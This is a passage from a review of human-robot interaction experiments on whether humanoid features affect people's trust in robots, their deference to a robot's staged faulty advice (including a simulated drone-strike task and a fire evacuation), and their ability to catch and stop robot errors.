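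The humanoid picture made no difference to the average trust rating and almost none to d′. Both results were about four times as likely if appearance had no effect as if it had one. The informative voice more than doubled d′, but questionnaires alone would have missed most of this effect. Average trust was 5.39 with the informative voice and 4.90 with the random voice, and the evidence for a difference was negligible. Among students who heard the random voice, those who trusted SAM more used its advice no better than the others.

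A problem with the comparison of looks is that students who had seen only one version rated the humanoid picture no more human-like than the lens. When 17 other people saw both pictures, they rated the humanoid much higher, and Carter and colleagues concluded that people need something to compare a picture with before such ratings mean much. That may be right, but a still picture in the corner of a screen may also have made little impression on people who were busy looking at ships. A full-sized robot at the next workstation would be harder to ignore.

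The informative voice was also unrealistically accurate, because its pitch rose every time SAM was wrong and only then. A robot that could detect its own mistakes so perfectly could instead stop and ask for help. The result fits HATEM, since only the informative voice helped people predict errors, but an equally accurate warning light might have worked just as well.

Carter and colleagues reported d′ but not the threshold c. Their experiment therefore doesn't rule out that a humanoid body may have made people readier to accept both good and bad advice, a shift like the one in Benk and Miller's word task.

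### Advice on whether to kill

The students at the periscope found out at once when SAM had misled them. Supervisors often have to decide without such immediate feedback. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) used a simulated drone mission to study advice under this kind of uncertainty.

On each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs, each for about two-thirds of a second. A symbol on each photograph marked it as a site of enemies or of civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the participant answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. Before the trials, the researchers had shown participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from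 a drone strike, so that they would take the decision seriously.

The robot gave random advice, which contradicted the participant on half of the trials. It had introduced itself as a system that could process such images but made mistakes, and had told participants that the final decision was theirs.

The first experiment used RoboThespian, a humanoid 1.75 m tall with moving arms and an animated face. Of 135 students, about half sat across from the robot and the rest saw it projected at the same height. The students reversed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed with them and kept it 98.8% of the time when the robot agreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% on first answers to 53.8% after the robot had disagreed, which is not much better than chance. The robot's physical presence in the room made no difference.

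The second experiment tested the effect of the robot's human features on 423 people online. One group had the animated RoboThespian, which reacted to their choices with speech, gestures and facial expressions. A second group had a motionless machine with cameras, which spoke similar responses. A third had the same machine, but after a spoken introduction it gave its verdicts only in a text box. People reversed their answers after 67.9% of disagreements in the first group, 68.9% in the second and 65.1% in the third.

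Holbrook and colleagues report this as a modest effect of anthropomorphism and attribute it largely to the conversation. The figures for the first two groups support that explanation. Both robots talked, but people deferred slightly less often to the one with a humanoid body.

Even the effect of conversation is doubtful. Each person faced six disagreements, so the percentages being compared, 67.9% and 65.1%, are each based on about 850 decisions. A simple test finds no significant difference between them, even if it treats every decision as independent, which makes a significant result more likely. Holbrook and colleagues did find a significant interaction (p = .011), but it compares the effect of the robot's disagreement with the effect of its agreement, so it also depends on the rare cases in which people changed their answer after the robot had agreed with them. The safest reading is that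 people deferred about two-thirds of the time, whatever the robot looked like.

It is less clear whether participants deferred too much. They gave up good answers for the robot's random ones, and their accuracy fell sharply. But they got no feedback on earlier trials, so they had no direct way to discover that its answers were random. They were also unsure of themselves, with an average confidence of about 55 out of 100. Given both, it wasn't foolish to accept a second opinion from a machine that seemed built for the job. Including an accurate robot would have shown whether people could tell good advice from bad or simply accepted both.

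People's ratings of the robot's intelligence predicted their behaviour better than its shape did, and those who rated it as more intelligent reversed their answers more often. The average intelligence ratings for the humanoid, the talking machine and the text-box machine were 4.00, 4.17 and 3.97 out of 5, with no significant differences between them. If people defer to a robot because they think it is competent, and a humanoid body doesn't make it seem more competent at recognising photographs, then the body shouldn't affect how often they defer. A humanoid body might matter more in a task that people associate with human skill. Holbrook and colleagues suggest judging someone's intentions as an example.

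### Uncertainty and social pressure

Psychologists distinguish two ways others can sway a person's judgement. Under informational influence, she treats their answer as evidence about what is true. Under normative influence, she goes along with them to be accepted or to avoid friction, even if she thinks they are wrong. The drone experiment created ideal conditions for informational influence, because participants had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's verdict.

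A humanoid body probably matters more for normative influence, which works through social pressure, than for informational influence, which works through the information a source provides. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* reviews earlier work and concludes that computers and robots reliably sway people as sources of information, especially when a task is hard or rushed. When the right answer was plain to see, as in judging the length of lines, robots and on-screen characters generally failed to create social pressure unless they had strong human-like cues, such as a human appearance or gaze. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, a study of students who met a robot with a wrong solution to a maths problem, cites similar evidence that informational influence was about equally strong from computers, robots and people, while normative influence came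 mainly from people.

Much of a supervisor's work resembles the line task more than the drone mission. She can see for herself, for example, when a robot's hand has closed on nothing. The danger would be that she feels awkward about overruling a robot with a face. According to *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, adults in many studies have resisted robots that gave plainly wrong answers, although children under ten tended to go along with them. So the pressure on adults to go along with a robot seems weak, at least with the robots researchers have used so far.

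### Following a faulty robot without a human body

People can over-rely on a robot that looks little like a person. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known demonstration, a staged fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The robot was a brightly coloured mobile machine with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. Its only human-like feature was a pair of white, lit-up "arms" that served as pointers.

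In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the robot led each volunteer to a conference room. It took some of them into the wrong room on the way and drove in a circle twice. While the volunteer completed a survey behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and an alarm went off. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit she had come in through.

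All 26 volunteers in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just watched it navigate badly. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot stopped on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down, or it pointed during the fire to a dark room with furniture in the way. Even when the robot pointed to the dark room, most people did not leave the way they had come in, and some followed its directions.

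These results measure behaviour under something like real pressure, which is rare in this field. They don't show that the robot caused the behaviour, because every volunteer met a robot, and nobody knows how many would have followed a printed arrow to the back exit. The known way out also led through a smoky hallway, and going away from smoke is reasonable. The dark-room tests are better evidence of over-reliance, because people could see that the room was a poor place to go, but the tests were small and exploratory.

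The emergency itself may have mattered. Georgia Tech reports that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people stopped trusting a robot once it had made mistakes. The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure under the time pressure of the emergency. Its label, "Emergency Guide Robot", may have helped by implying competence. In a later simulated evacuation, people were more likely to follow a robot against the crowd if it explained its directions (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020, *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*).

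People may also follow a robot after they have begun to doubt it. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) examined how people respond when a family healthcare robot contradicts a person's memory. Participants tended to side with the robot, and many were still likely to follow its recommendation when they suspected a malfunction or outside interference. In signal detection terms, these people had noticed a warning sign but needed more evidence before acting on it. Better displays of the robot's condition might not help them much, because they already suspect a fault. They may need an easy way to check, or permission to stop the robot on suspicion alone.

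A human form could still make oversight worse. All 26 people in the fire experiment followed a plain robot, so the experiment couldn't have detected whether more people would follow a humanoid. But the result means that replacing humanoids with plain machines wouldn't remove the problem.

### Requests and the size of the body

*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reports in its review of earlier work that several experiments varied how human-like a robot was and found no significant effect on whether people did what it requested. A personal connection to the robot may not matter much either. In *Customisation's impact on strengthening affective bonds and decision-making with socially assistive robots*, people who had customised their robot were no more compliant than others. Both groups pumped up a balloon in a game more times when the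 robot suggested it, although they knew it had no more information than they did.

Physical presence has had more effect than human shape in some of this work, though the results are mixed. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) cites an experiment by Kontogiorgos and colleagues in which people were more willing to go on using a robot than a smart speaker after it had failed. It also cites evidence from healthcare that people follow instructions from a robot more than from a tablet. Holbrook and colleagues found their humanoid equally persuasive on a screen and in person, but they mention an experiment in which people were more likely to throw books in the bin when the robot that suggested it was in the room. A robot arm is also physically present, so these findings concern robots in general, not just humanoids. They suggest caution about applying results from online experiments to a factory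 floor.

Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) found in *A Matter of Height* that a robot's size can matter too. They built a wheeled service table from stackable modules so that they could change only its height. Forty-four students each finished a short computer task and believed the experiment was over. While they waited for the researcher to return, the table rolled in with a tablet showing an invitation to answer 300 more questions.

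Students who met the 95 cm version of the wheeled table answered an average of 132.9 questions, while those who met the 132 cm version answered 80.6 (p = .05). The students who met the taller table also reported more discomfort, although they thought it no less competent. Faber and colleagues had noted that people usually comply more with taller people, so the students were not simply responding to the table's height as they would to a person's.

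The finding needs repeating, because each group had only 22 students and the result was of borderline significance. Agreeing to fill in a tedious questionnaire is also a favour rather than a failure of oversight, since it does no harm. But the experiment points to a flaw in many comparisons of humanoids with other machines: the two robots often differ in height as well as shape, as in Crowell and colleagues' comparison of the NAO with the PeopleBot. If people defer more or less to a full-sized walking humanoid than to a knee-high cart, the experimenter can't attribute the difference to the human shape without also testing a cart as tall as the humanoid.

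## Experiments on watching robots and catching their errors

A supervisor who would never follow a robot's bad advice can still fail at oversight by looking at the wrong part of the robot, or by looking at the right part and not taking in what she sees. Several laboratories have studied this by recording where people look, how soon they stop a robot, or how many faults they find. Most experiments that varied a humanlike feature varied only the robot's eyes, so they are evidence about faces rather than whole bodies.

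### A face on an industrial arm

Onnasch and Hildebrandt (2021), in *Impact of anthropomorphic robot design on trust and attention in industrial human-robot interaction*, tracked people's eye movements while they worked with an industrial robot that did or did not have human features. According to Pilacinski, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *The robot eyes don't have it*, the robot was a real one-armed Sawyer, a factory machine with a built-in screen, and the researchers could switch its animated face on or off. An eye tracker records where a person's gaze comes to rest, and researchers count these rests, called fixations, in areas such as the arm, the screen or the workpiece.

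The robot's human features drew people's gaze away from the areas that mattered for the task. When the robot had these features, people also perceived it as less reliable, and their trusting behaviour fell more steeply after it failed. Roesler and Onnasch also found that an industrial robot seemed less reliable with a human-like design, in *The Effect of Anthropomorphism and Failure Comprehensibility on Human-Robot Trust*.

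The lower ratings contradict the social rules account, which predicts more trust in a human-like robot. The steeper fall after a failure matches the disappointed expectations account. Together, the results suggest two opposing effects on oversight. Someone who doubts a robot should watch it more closely, but if she watches its face, she may still miss the loose screw. We can't tell from gaze and trust alone which effect is stronger.

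It's also unclear whether the face distracted people because it was a face, since anything that moves on a screen may catch the eye. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2025), 42 people watched a Sawyer robot whose screen showed simple cartoon-like eyes, arrows or nothing. Over six arm movements, people looked at the screen an average of 9.5 times when it showed eyes, 9.1 times when it showed arrows and 2.1 times when it was blank. They looked at the arm somewhat less often with the eyes than with the blank screen (24.5 fixations against 28.6), but the differences between the groups were not significant. However, the eyes and arrows pointed at the robot's next target, so people had a reason to look at them.

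### Saying "stop"

*Mirror Eyes* (Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring oversight. At the Honda Research Institute Europe, 33 people, mostly students and researchers in engineering and the natural sciences, supervised a robot with a humanoid torso, two arms and a movable head. The head had two movable ears and a screen that showed its eyes. Each participant asked the robot to put a can or a bottle on a red or white plate, watched it work and said "stop" if it made a mistake.

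The researchers staged early faults, in which the robot picked up the wrong object, and late faults, in which it picked up the right object but took it to the wrong plate. They produced both by telling the language model that controlled the robot to misinterpret certain labels, such as "ketchup bottle". Each participant worked with two versions of the head, in random order, and saw one early fault, one late fault and one correct action with each.

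In both versions, the head and eyes turned towards whatever the robot was attending to. In the mirror version, each pupil also displayed a live picture of that object or place, like a reflection. If the robot had confused the can with the bottle, a small bottle appeared in its eyes before its hand reached the real one. The researchers didn't mention the eyes to participants.

| Fault | Plain eyes: average stop time | Mirror eyes: average stop time | Earliest stop, plain | Earliest stop, mirror |
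|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (wrong object) | 5.52 s | 4.66 s | 2.4 s | 2.38 s |
| Late (wrong plate) | 15.76 s | 14.58 s | 14.09 s | 4.29 s |

People stopped the robot earlier with the mirror eyes. Krüger and colleagues found a significant effect when they tested early and late faults together (F(1,124) = 6.13, p < .05), with no sign that it differed between the two (p = .70). They did not test each kind separately. Judging by the averages and spreads, the 0.86-second difference for early faults would not be significant if the two conditions were treated as separate groups, although comparing each person's own times in the two conditions might give a clearer result.

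The earliest stops for late faults are more striking than the averages. With plain eyes, nobody stopped a late fault before 14 seconds. With mirror eyes, a few people stopped it about 10 seconds sooner, because the robot looked at the wrong plate long before its arm moved there. Most of the others also seemed to notice that the robot was looking at the wrong plate, but they waited for the arm to confirm it, which in signal detection terms means they set a high threshold for acting. The same wait in a kitchen might lead to a broken glass, but it was reasonable, since a robot may look at a plate because it is about to use it or because it is scanning the table.

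The mirror eyes improved people's sense of understanding the robot far more than their speed in stopping it. On a questionnaire about how well they could perceive, understand and predict the robot's information processing, the average score rose from 3.42 to 4.90, an effect size (d) of about 1.4. The effect size for stop times was about 0.4 for early faults and 0.5 for late ones. The questionnaire alone would have overstated how much the mirror eyes helped people intervene.

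The average stop time also excludes faults that nobody stopped, and Krüger and colleagues report neither missed faults nor needless stops. If the mirror eyes simply made participants quicker to say "stop", participants might also have interrupted more correct actions. Participants knew they were looking for errors, and two out of three actions were faulty, which keeps people alert. The session also took only about 15 minutes.

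The experiment compared two heads, both with eyes, on the same humanoid torso, so it can't show whether a humanoid is easier or harder to supervise than a plain machine. The useful addition was a picture, shown in the eyes, of what they were looking at. Human eyes don't show this, at least not visibly from across a table. A small screen on the wrist of an ordinary arm, showing the object it was about to grasp, might have worked as well.

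### Eyes that point to the next target

The experiments with Sawyer tested whether people can use a robot's eyes to predict its next move. Six coloured squares lay on a table in front of the robot. On each trial, the arm reached towards one of them for six seconds, and the participant tapped the matching square on a tablet as soon as she could tell which it was. Choosing sooner gave her more time for the short memory task that followed. The eyes or arrows turned to the target one second before the arm moved. On two trials in the middle of the session, they pointed to the wrong square.

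In their first study, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch did not explain the cues. People who saw eyes looked at the correct square after 2.87 seconds on average, against 3.01 for arrows and 3.30 for the blank screen. The difference between eyes and the blank screen was significant in the first and last of the three blocks of trials. But people did not choose the square significantly sooner. Some couldn't tell whether the eyes indicated the front or back row, so they waited for the arm, as Honda's participants did.

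Only 9 of the 28 people who saw eyes or arrows noticed that the cues had pointed to the wrong square. Most said they never used the cues or used them only sometimes. Ignoring a robot's head may spare a supervisor most of the harm from misleading cues, but it also means she gets little help from correct ones.

Eleven of the 42 participants reported a fault that didn't exist. Sawyer's joints made the arm take a curved path, which these people mistook for an error. One suggested that the robot was "faking" a move towards the wrong square, and others said it had "decided at the last moment". They were attributing intentions to an industrial arm that participants rated at about 10 out of 100 for humanlike appearance. Trust fell during the first block, when nothing had gone wrong, and rose during the block with the misleading cues. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch suspect people were getting used to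 the arm's movements. A supervisor with the same misunderstanding would stop correct actions until she learned how the arm normally moves.

In *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026) improved the cues and ran the experiment twice, with 42 new people each time. They told participants that the cues showed the next target and demonstrated this before the task. They also exaggerated the difference between near and far squares and kept the eyes fixed on the target while the arm reached.

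| | First study: eyes | First study: arrows | Replication: eyes | Replication: arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to look at the correct square | 2.51 s | 2.93 s | 2.48 s | 2.59 s |
| Noticed the misleading cues | 13 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

Without cues, people took 3.27 seconds to look at the correct square in the first study and 3.04 in the replication. This time the eyes also helped people predict the target sooner, as long as the cues were right. Once the cues had misled people, the advantage disappeared for the rest of that block, then largely returned when the cues were reliable again. Pupil Labs' *Can Robots Communicate Intention with a Simple Glance?*, a summary by the maker of the eye tracker, adds that after being misled, people looked less at the screen and more at the arm, which was good calibration because the arm was then the better guide.

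Far more people noticed the misleading cues in these two studies than in the 2025 one. The instructions may explain this, but the researchers changed several things at once, so we can't be sure. They also asked about faulty behaviour only at the end of the session, so the answers show what people remembered rather than whether they would have stopped the robot in time.

Whether the cue looked human mattered much less than the information it gave. People noticed misleading eyes and misleading arrows almost equally often. The eyes tended to guide attention faster than the arrows, but the difference was seldom statistically significant. The eyes also did not reliably make the robot seem more human, so people can follow a robot's gaze without seeing it as a person. In the first study, people rated how humanlike the robot looked at 18 out of 100 with eyes and 11 with arrows. In the replication,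 the ratings were 8 and 9.

More realistic eyes may even be worse at directing people's attention. Onnasch, Schweidler and Schmidt (2023), in *The potential of robot eyes as predictive cues in HRI*, had 39 people identify a letter, F or T, that appeared at one of eight places in a room drawn on a computer screen. Just before it appeared, a pair of eyes or arrows pointed to one of the places, correctly about four times in five. People responded fastest with one of two abstract robot designs (712 milliseconds on average) and slowest with photographs of human eyes (812 milliseconds). They were significantly faster with either abstract design than with the photographs, but Onnasch and colleagues report no significant advantage over arrows.

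The researchers suggest that abstract eyes trigger the same automatic response as human eyes and are easier to see because they have cleaner lines and higher contrast. However, people who saw the abstract eyes were also faster when the eyes pointed to the wrong place. If the abstract eyes had directed attention more strongly, a wrong direction should have slowed those people more than it slowed the others, but the slowdown did not differ significantly between the designs. With only about ten people per design, some of the difference may reflect who was in each group. The study also had no robot for participants to supervise.

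### When a human feature informs and when it distracts

Giving a robot eyes doesn't always help, even when they move naturally. In Pilacinski and colleagues' experiment at the University of Coimbra, 38 people in virtual reality took tools from a simulated Baxter, an industrial robot with two arms and a screen for a head. With the eyes switched on, people rated their trust in the robot only 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference that was statistically significant (p = .002) but too small to matter. They also took longer to do the task (p = .045), particularly when the robot stood farther away.

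The researchers also found smaller pupils when the eyes were on, and suggest that people worked better and were more comfortable with the eyeless robot. But pupils also shrink in brighter light, and a screen showing eyes may have been brighter than a blank one. The longer task times are better evidence that the eyes hindered people, but they don't show worse oversight, because the robot made no errors for people to catch.

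Baxter's eyes followed its hand during the movement, so they gave people something extra to look at but no information they couldn't get from the hand itself. Sawyer's eyes turned to the target before the arm moved, and Honda's mirror eyes showed which object the robot had selected. In both cases, people could get information from the face that wasn't yet available from the arm.

| Experiment | What the eyes or face showed | Effect |
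|---|---|---|
| Onnasch and Hildebrandt | nothing that matched the robot's motion | gaze moved away from the task |
| Pilacinski and colleagues | where the hand already was | slower work, trust barely higher |
| Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2025 | the next target, without explanation | quicker looks at the target, no quicker predictions |
| Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2026 | the next target, with explanation | quicker looks and predictions while the cues were right |
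| Krüger and colleagues | a picture of the object or plate | earlier stops |

The description of Onnasch and Hildebrandt's robot comes from Onnasch and colleagues, who cite the experiment as evidence that decorative eyes can be harmful if they don't match the robot's motion. The experiments used different tasks and measures, so the pattern in the table is only a hypothesis. A direct test would compare how many faults people catch when the same robot has eyes that look ahead, eyes that follow its hand, or no eyes.

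If the pattern holds, a humanoid's head helps a supervisor when it shows the robot's next action early and accurately, and the supervisor knows how to read it. These results support the readability account, but arrows gave much of the same benefit as eyes, so a manufacturer could provide most of it without a face.

### Looking at the boards and missing the defects

People can also miss faults they are looking straight at, even when the robot has no face to distract them. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether people put less effort into an inspection when a robot has already done it, a form of social loafing (working less hard in a team than alone). The robot was Panda, an industrial arm that appeared to photograph circuit boards with a webcam in its gripper, but the researchers had prepared its results in advance.

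Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except for a small square that the students moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student uncovered. One group worked alone, and the other checked boards that Panda had apparently already inspected, with its red marks around the defects. Panda marked every defect in the first three quarters of the task, then missed five in the last quarter.

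Students who checked Panda's work found an average of 3.3 of those five defects (66%), and students who worked alone found 4.2 (85%), an effect size d of about 0.7. Cymek and colleagues report p = .029, which appears to be one-sided, since a two-sided test with their test statistic would give about .07. They predicted the direction in advance, so a one-sided test is defensible, but the finding is tentative because the study used only five defects and 42 people.

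The two groups seemed to work equally hard. Both uncovered roughly 90% of each board, and both sped up from about 19 seconds per image to about 11. They also gave similar ratings for their effort, their performance and how responsible they felt. Cymek and colleagues think that the students who worked with Panda kept up the search routine but paid less attention to what they saw. They compare this to a study of airline pilots, most of whom looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but didn't notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

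If that's right, gaze is an incomplete measure of oversight. An eye tracker can show that a supervisor looked at the robot's hand, but not that she realised it was empty. Ratings of responsibility are no better a guide, since students who missed more defects felt no less responsible. In Hinds and colleagues' experiment with Chip, a human-like cover made people feel less responsible, but the students' results give no reason to assume that people who feel less responsible also miss more.

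Factors other than inattention could also explain the result. Students who worked alone had spent three quarters of the session finding defects. The others had seen every defect already marked, so they'd had less practice at spotting an unmarked one. They may also have wanted clearer evidence before contradicting a robot that had always been right. Without a count of the sound parts that each group marked as defective, we can't tell whether the students with the robot were worse at detecting defects or more reluctant to mark them.

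The inspection as a whole improved with the robot, even though the students did their own part less well. Panda marked 91 of the 96 defects. If the students left its marks in place and found 3.3 of the other five, each team caught about 98% of the defects, compared with about 80% for people working alone. The students' weaker performance would matter more if the robot tended to miss the most dangerous defects.

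Panda looked nothing like a person and worked behind a partition, so a robot doesn't need a human form for people to check its work badly, though a human form could make the problem worse. Cymek and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on quality checks of chemical products, in which people who came after an accurate human checker checked less often over time and missed more defects than people working alone. If people treated a humanoid as they would a reliable colleague, they might check its work less often as well as less attentively. The experiment with Panda can't test this because it used no other kind of robot.

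### Checking less as the robot keeps succeeding

A supervisor who sees a robot succeed day after day has good reason to check it less, but it is hard to know how much less. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) asked 110 people to imagine being on a 28-day safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day, they chose between staying in the jungle, with entertaining videos, and taking a dull car trip to a village, where they could check on the feeding and call for help if it had failed. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three days in a row in the fourth. The cat died if nobody stepped in.

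| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 (failures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust after each week (0–10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average control calls in the week | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Sixty-four of the 110 cats died. Someone who called every other day, or three to four times a week, would have caught at least one of the three failed feedings. People called about that often at the start, but by the third week the average number of calls had fallen by more than a quarter.

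People also had less evidence for their trust than they may have realised. They saw the feeding results only when they called, so by the end of the third week the average participant had seen about eight successful feedings, not 21. Eight successes can't rule out a fairly high failure rate, because a robot that failed on 31% of days would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05), if its failures were independent. As people check less, they also collect less of the evidence that could show them that checking less was a mistake.

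The same calculation applies to a humanoid on a production line. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 actions, a supervisor needs to see about 3,000 actions without a fault. If the work changes, for example because the factory changes the parts or the lighting, that record becomes weaker evidence of how often the robot will fail.

Before the trip, some participants watched a video of the robot preparing food successfully, while others saw one of it failing. Average trust started at 6.5 in the first group and 3.5 in the second, but after one week the averages were 7.6 and 6.8. The video had no significant effect on the number of calls or on how many cats died, so trust ratings were again a poor guide to behaviour.

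Customer reviews had a different effect. People who had read positive reviews trusted the robot more at the start (5.3 against 4.7) but less after it failed (2.98 against 3.87). The disappointed expectations account predicts the same pattern for a humanoid, but here the expectations came from reviews. The experiment doesn't test whether a human-like shape encourages overtrust, as Ullrich and colleagues warn it may, because everyone dealt with the same kind of feeding robot.

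The cat and the safari were imaginary, so we can infer little about real pet owners from the number of deaths. Participants who owned a pet lost the cat somewhat less often than the others (51% against 63%), but the difference wasn't significant. The fall in checking is more credible because it follows from an ordinary trade-off between a tedious precaution and something more enjoyable. A humanoid's owner faces the same trade-off if she has to interrupt her evening to watch it load the dishwasher.

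The social rules account predicts that people will check a humanoid less than a plain machine, while HATEM predicts no difference after practice. None of the experiments described here tested this by comparing the two kinds of robot over a long period in which faults are rare. The session with Honda's torso took about 15 minutes, and the sessions with Sawyer took about 40. The circuit board task lasted about 90 minutes but used only one robot arm, and the four weeks in the cat-feeding experiment were imaginary.

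A proper comparison would need many participants. Suppose people catch 80% of a plain machine's faults and 70% of a humanoid's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need to stage about 290 faults for each robot. At five faults per 90-minute session, as in the circuit board experiment, that means at least 58 people per robot, and more if some people are consistently better at catching faults than others. Staging more faults per session would require fewer people, but it would also keep them alert, which a long vigilance study needs to avoid.

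## The mistakes people expect from robots and the mistakes robots make

A supervisor can't check everything a robot does, so she looks hardest for the mistakes she expects. If a human-like body makes her expect human mistakes, she may be slow to notice a mistake no person would make. There is good evidence that robots make such mistakes. It is much less clear that a human-like design changes which mistakes people expect, partly because researchers have usually asked people how much they trust a robot after a mistake, not which mistakes they had been watching for.

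### Pink bricks and illegal moves

Two experiments varied whether a robot was presented as human-like or technical and whether its fault was understandable or baffling. Both drew on the "easy-error" hypothesis of Madhavan and colleagues (2006), which holds that people lose more trust in a machine when it fails at something they would find easy. Roesler and Onnasch expected a baffling fault to reduce trust in a human-like robot more than in a technical one. They also expected that an understandable fault would not reduce trust in the human-like robot, because people would think they might have made the same mistake.

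Forty-four people, mostly students, built mock circuit boards from LEGO bricks with Sawyer, the one-armed industrial robot. Sawyer appeared to check each box of bricks with a light before handing it over. The participant then assembled the bricks and compared the result with a target board. In the human-like version, Sawyer had moving eyes on its screen and the instructions introduced it as a colleague named Tom. In the technical version, the screen showed the manufacturer's logo and the instructions described a tool. Two of the last eight boxes contained a brick of the wrong colour. The understandable fault was a light grey brick in place of a dark grey one, and the baffling fault was a pink brick.

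In *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, Roesler (2023) changed a robot's description but not its appearance. Fifty-one people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. An industrial arm pointed to a disk and then to a peg, and the participant made the move. Some participants read that the arm was a colleague named Paul, and others that it was a tool, model PR-5. The arm made one mistake, pointing either to a wrong but permitted peg or to a peg where the move would break the rules.

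| Average rating (0–100) | Before the work | After faultless work | After the fault or faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, wrong bricks (2020) | 73.9 | 80.2 | 73.3 |
| Perceived reliability, wrong bricks (2020) | 81.2 | 83.6 | 70.8 |
| Trust, wrong moves (2023) | – | 84.8 | 64.3 |
| Perceived reliability, wrong moves (2023) | – | 93.5 | 66.2 |

Trust fell after the faults in both experiments, but neither showed the predicted interaction, in which the human-like robot would lose more trust after baffling faults and less after understandable ones. People saw the human-like Sawyer as less reliable throughout (74.0 against 83.1) and tended to trust it less (71.6 against 80.1, p = .06).

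These null results are weak evidence against the idea. Roesler and Onnasch had about 11 people in each of their four groups. With groups that small, they had an 80% chance of finding the interaction only if the effect of the fault type differed between the two designs by about 1.7 standard deviations, which is very large. Roesler could not recruit as many people as planned. The human-like presentation also did not make either robot seem more human. In the 2023 experiment, people didn't find the illegal move harder to understand than the permitted one. In the brick experiment, the two mistakes did differ as intended, and people were much readier to say that they could have made the light grey mistake themselves (3.6 out of 5) than the pink one (2.4).

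Neither experiment shows whether people caught the faults. Roesler and Onnasch timed the assembly, expecting people who trusted the robot to check its bricks less carefully and so finish faster. The time fell by about a third with practice and did not rise after the faults, whatever the robot's design. They did not report how many wrong bricks people spotted. In the Tower of Hanoi experiment, participants had a printed list of the correct moves and a mock emergency button. Roesler had everyone press the button after the mistake to make sure they had all noticed it, so there were no differences in detection to compare.

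The pink brick also suggests a problem with the worry about humanoids. It was the less human of the two mistakes, but it must have been easier to see, since pink stands out among greys. A mistake may be obvious because it makes no sense in human terms.

A more troubling result for oversight from the 2023 experiment is that people who read about Paul found the arm more transparent than people who read about PR-5 (3.02 against 2.59 on a four-point scale, p = .011). The difference is fairly large, at about three quarters of a standard deviation, although the arm behaved identically and gave both groups the same information. Roesler warns that an illusion of transparency could leave people with a wrong idea of how the robot works. A supervisor who feels she understands a robot has less reason to find out what its faults look like. But the finding comes from one of a dozen tests on four subscales,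 and it would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for that many tests. It should be replicated before employers stop naming robots because of it.

### The explanations people expect

People may reveal how they think a robot works when they explain its behaviour. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots and described it as an autonomous household helper. Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has wheels and one arm, scores about 10 out of 100 for humanlikeness in the ABOT database. The small humanoid NAO scores 46, and Nadine, which has realistic skin and hair, scores 97. Each person read ten household actions, such as making coffee, and wrote the explanation they would expect from the robot.

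Kopecka and Such called an explanation anthropomorphic if it implied that the robot could perceive, think, want, feel or choose. "It saw creases in the fabric" counted, while an explanation that mentioned sensors or programming did not. Explanations were anthropomorphic 64% of the time for the Toyota robot, 72% for NAO and 74% for Nadine. The correlation with humanlikeness was statistically significant but small (ρ = .18, p = .018).

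People therefore explained even the least human robot's actions mostly in human terms, though this may be partly due to the coding. "The fridge was empty" counted as anthropomorphic because it implied that the robot had perceived the fridge, and "to keep the plant healthy" counted as a desire. But someone might say that a thermostat switched on "to keep the room warm" without believing that it wants anything. The difference in technical language is more informative. People referred to the robot's own sensors or scanning significantly more often for the Toyota robot than for either of the others. They were also less likely to expect a more human-looking robot to say that its user had told it to do something.

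The study was exploratory, and Kopecka and Such did not correct for the many correlations they tested. They used only one picture for each level of humanlikeness, so other differences between the robots could explain the results. The actions shown were ordinary chores, not faults. The study is still the closest evidence on what people assume about a humanoid's inner workings, which matters for supervision. Someone who thinks "it saw that the fridge was empty" takes for granted that the robot looked, and may be slower to suspect an error than someone who thinks "its sensor was triggered." This difference in suspicion is an inference, because nobody asked the participants to check a robot's work.

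### An animated robot that argues badly

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, kept the humanoid body the same and varied how it moved. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory with Pepper, the humanoid with a face, which was also used in the matching game. A hidden operator controlled it from a script. Pepper made eye contact, gestured and nodded with half of the men, and delivered the same lines to the other half without moving.

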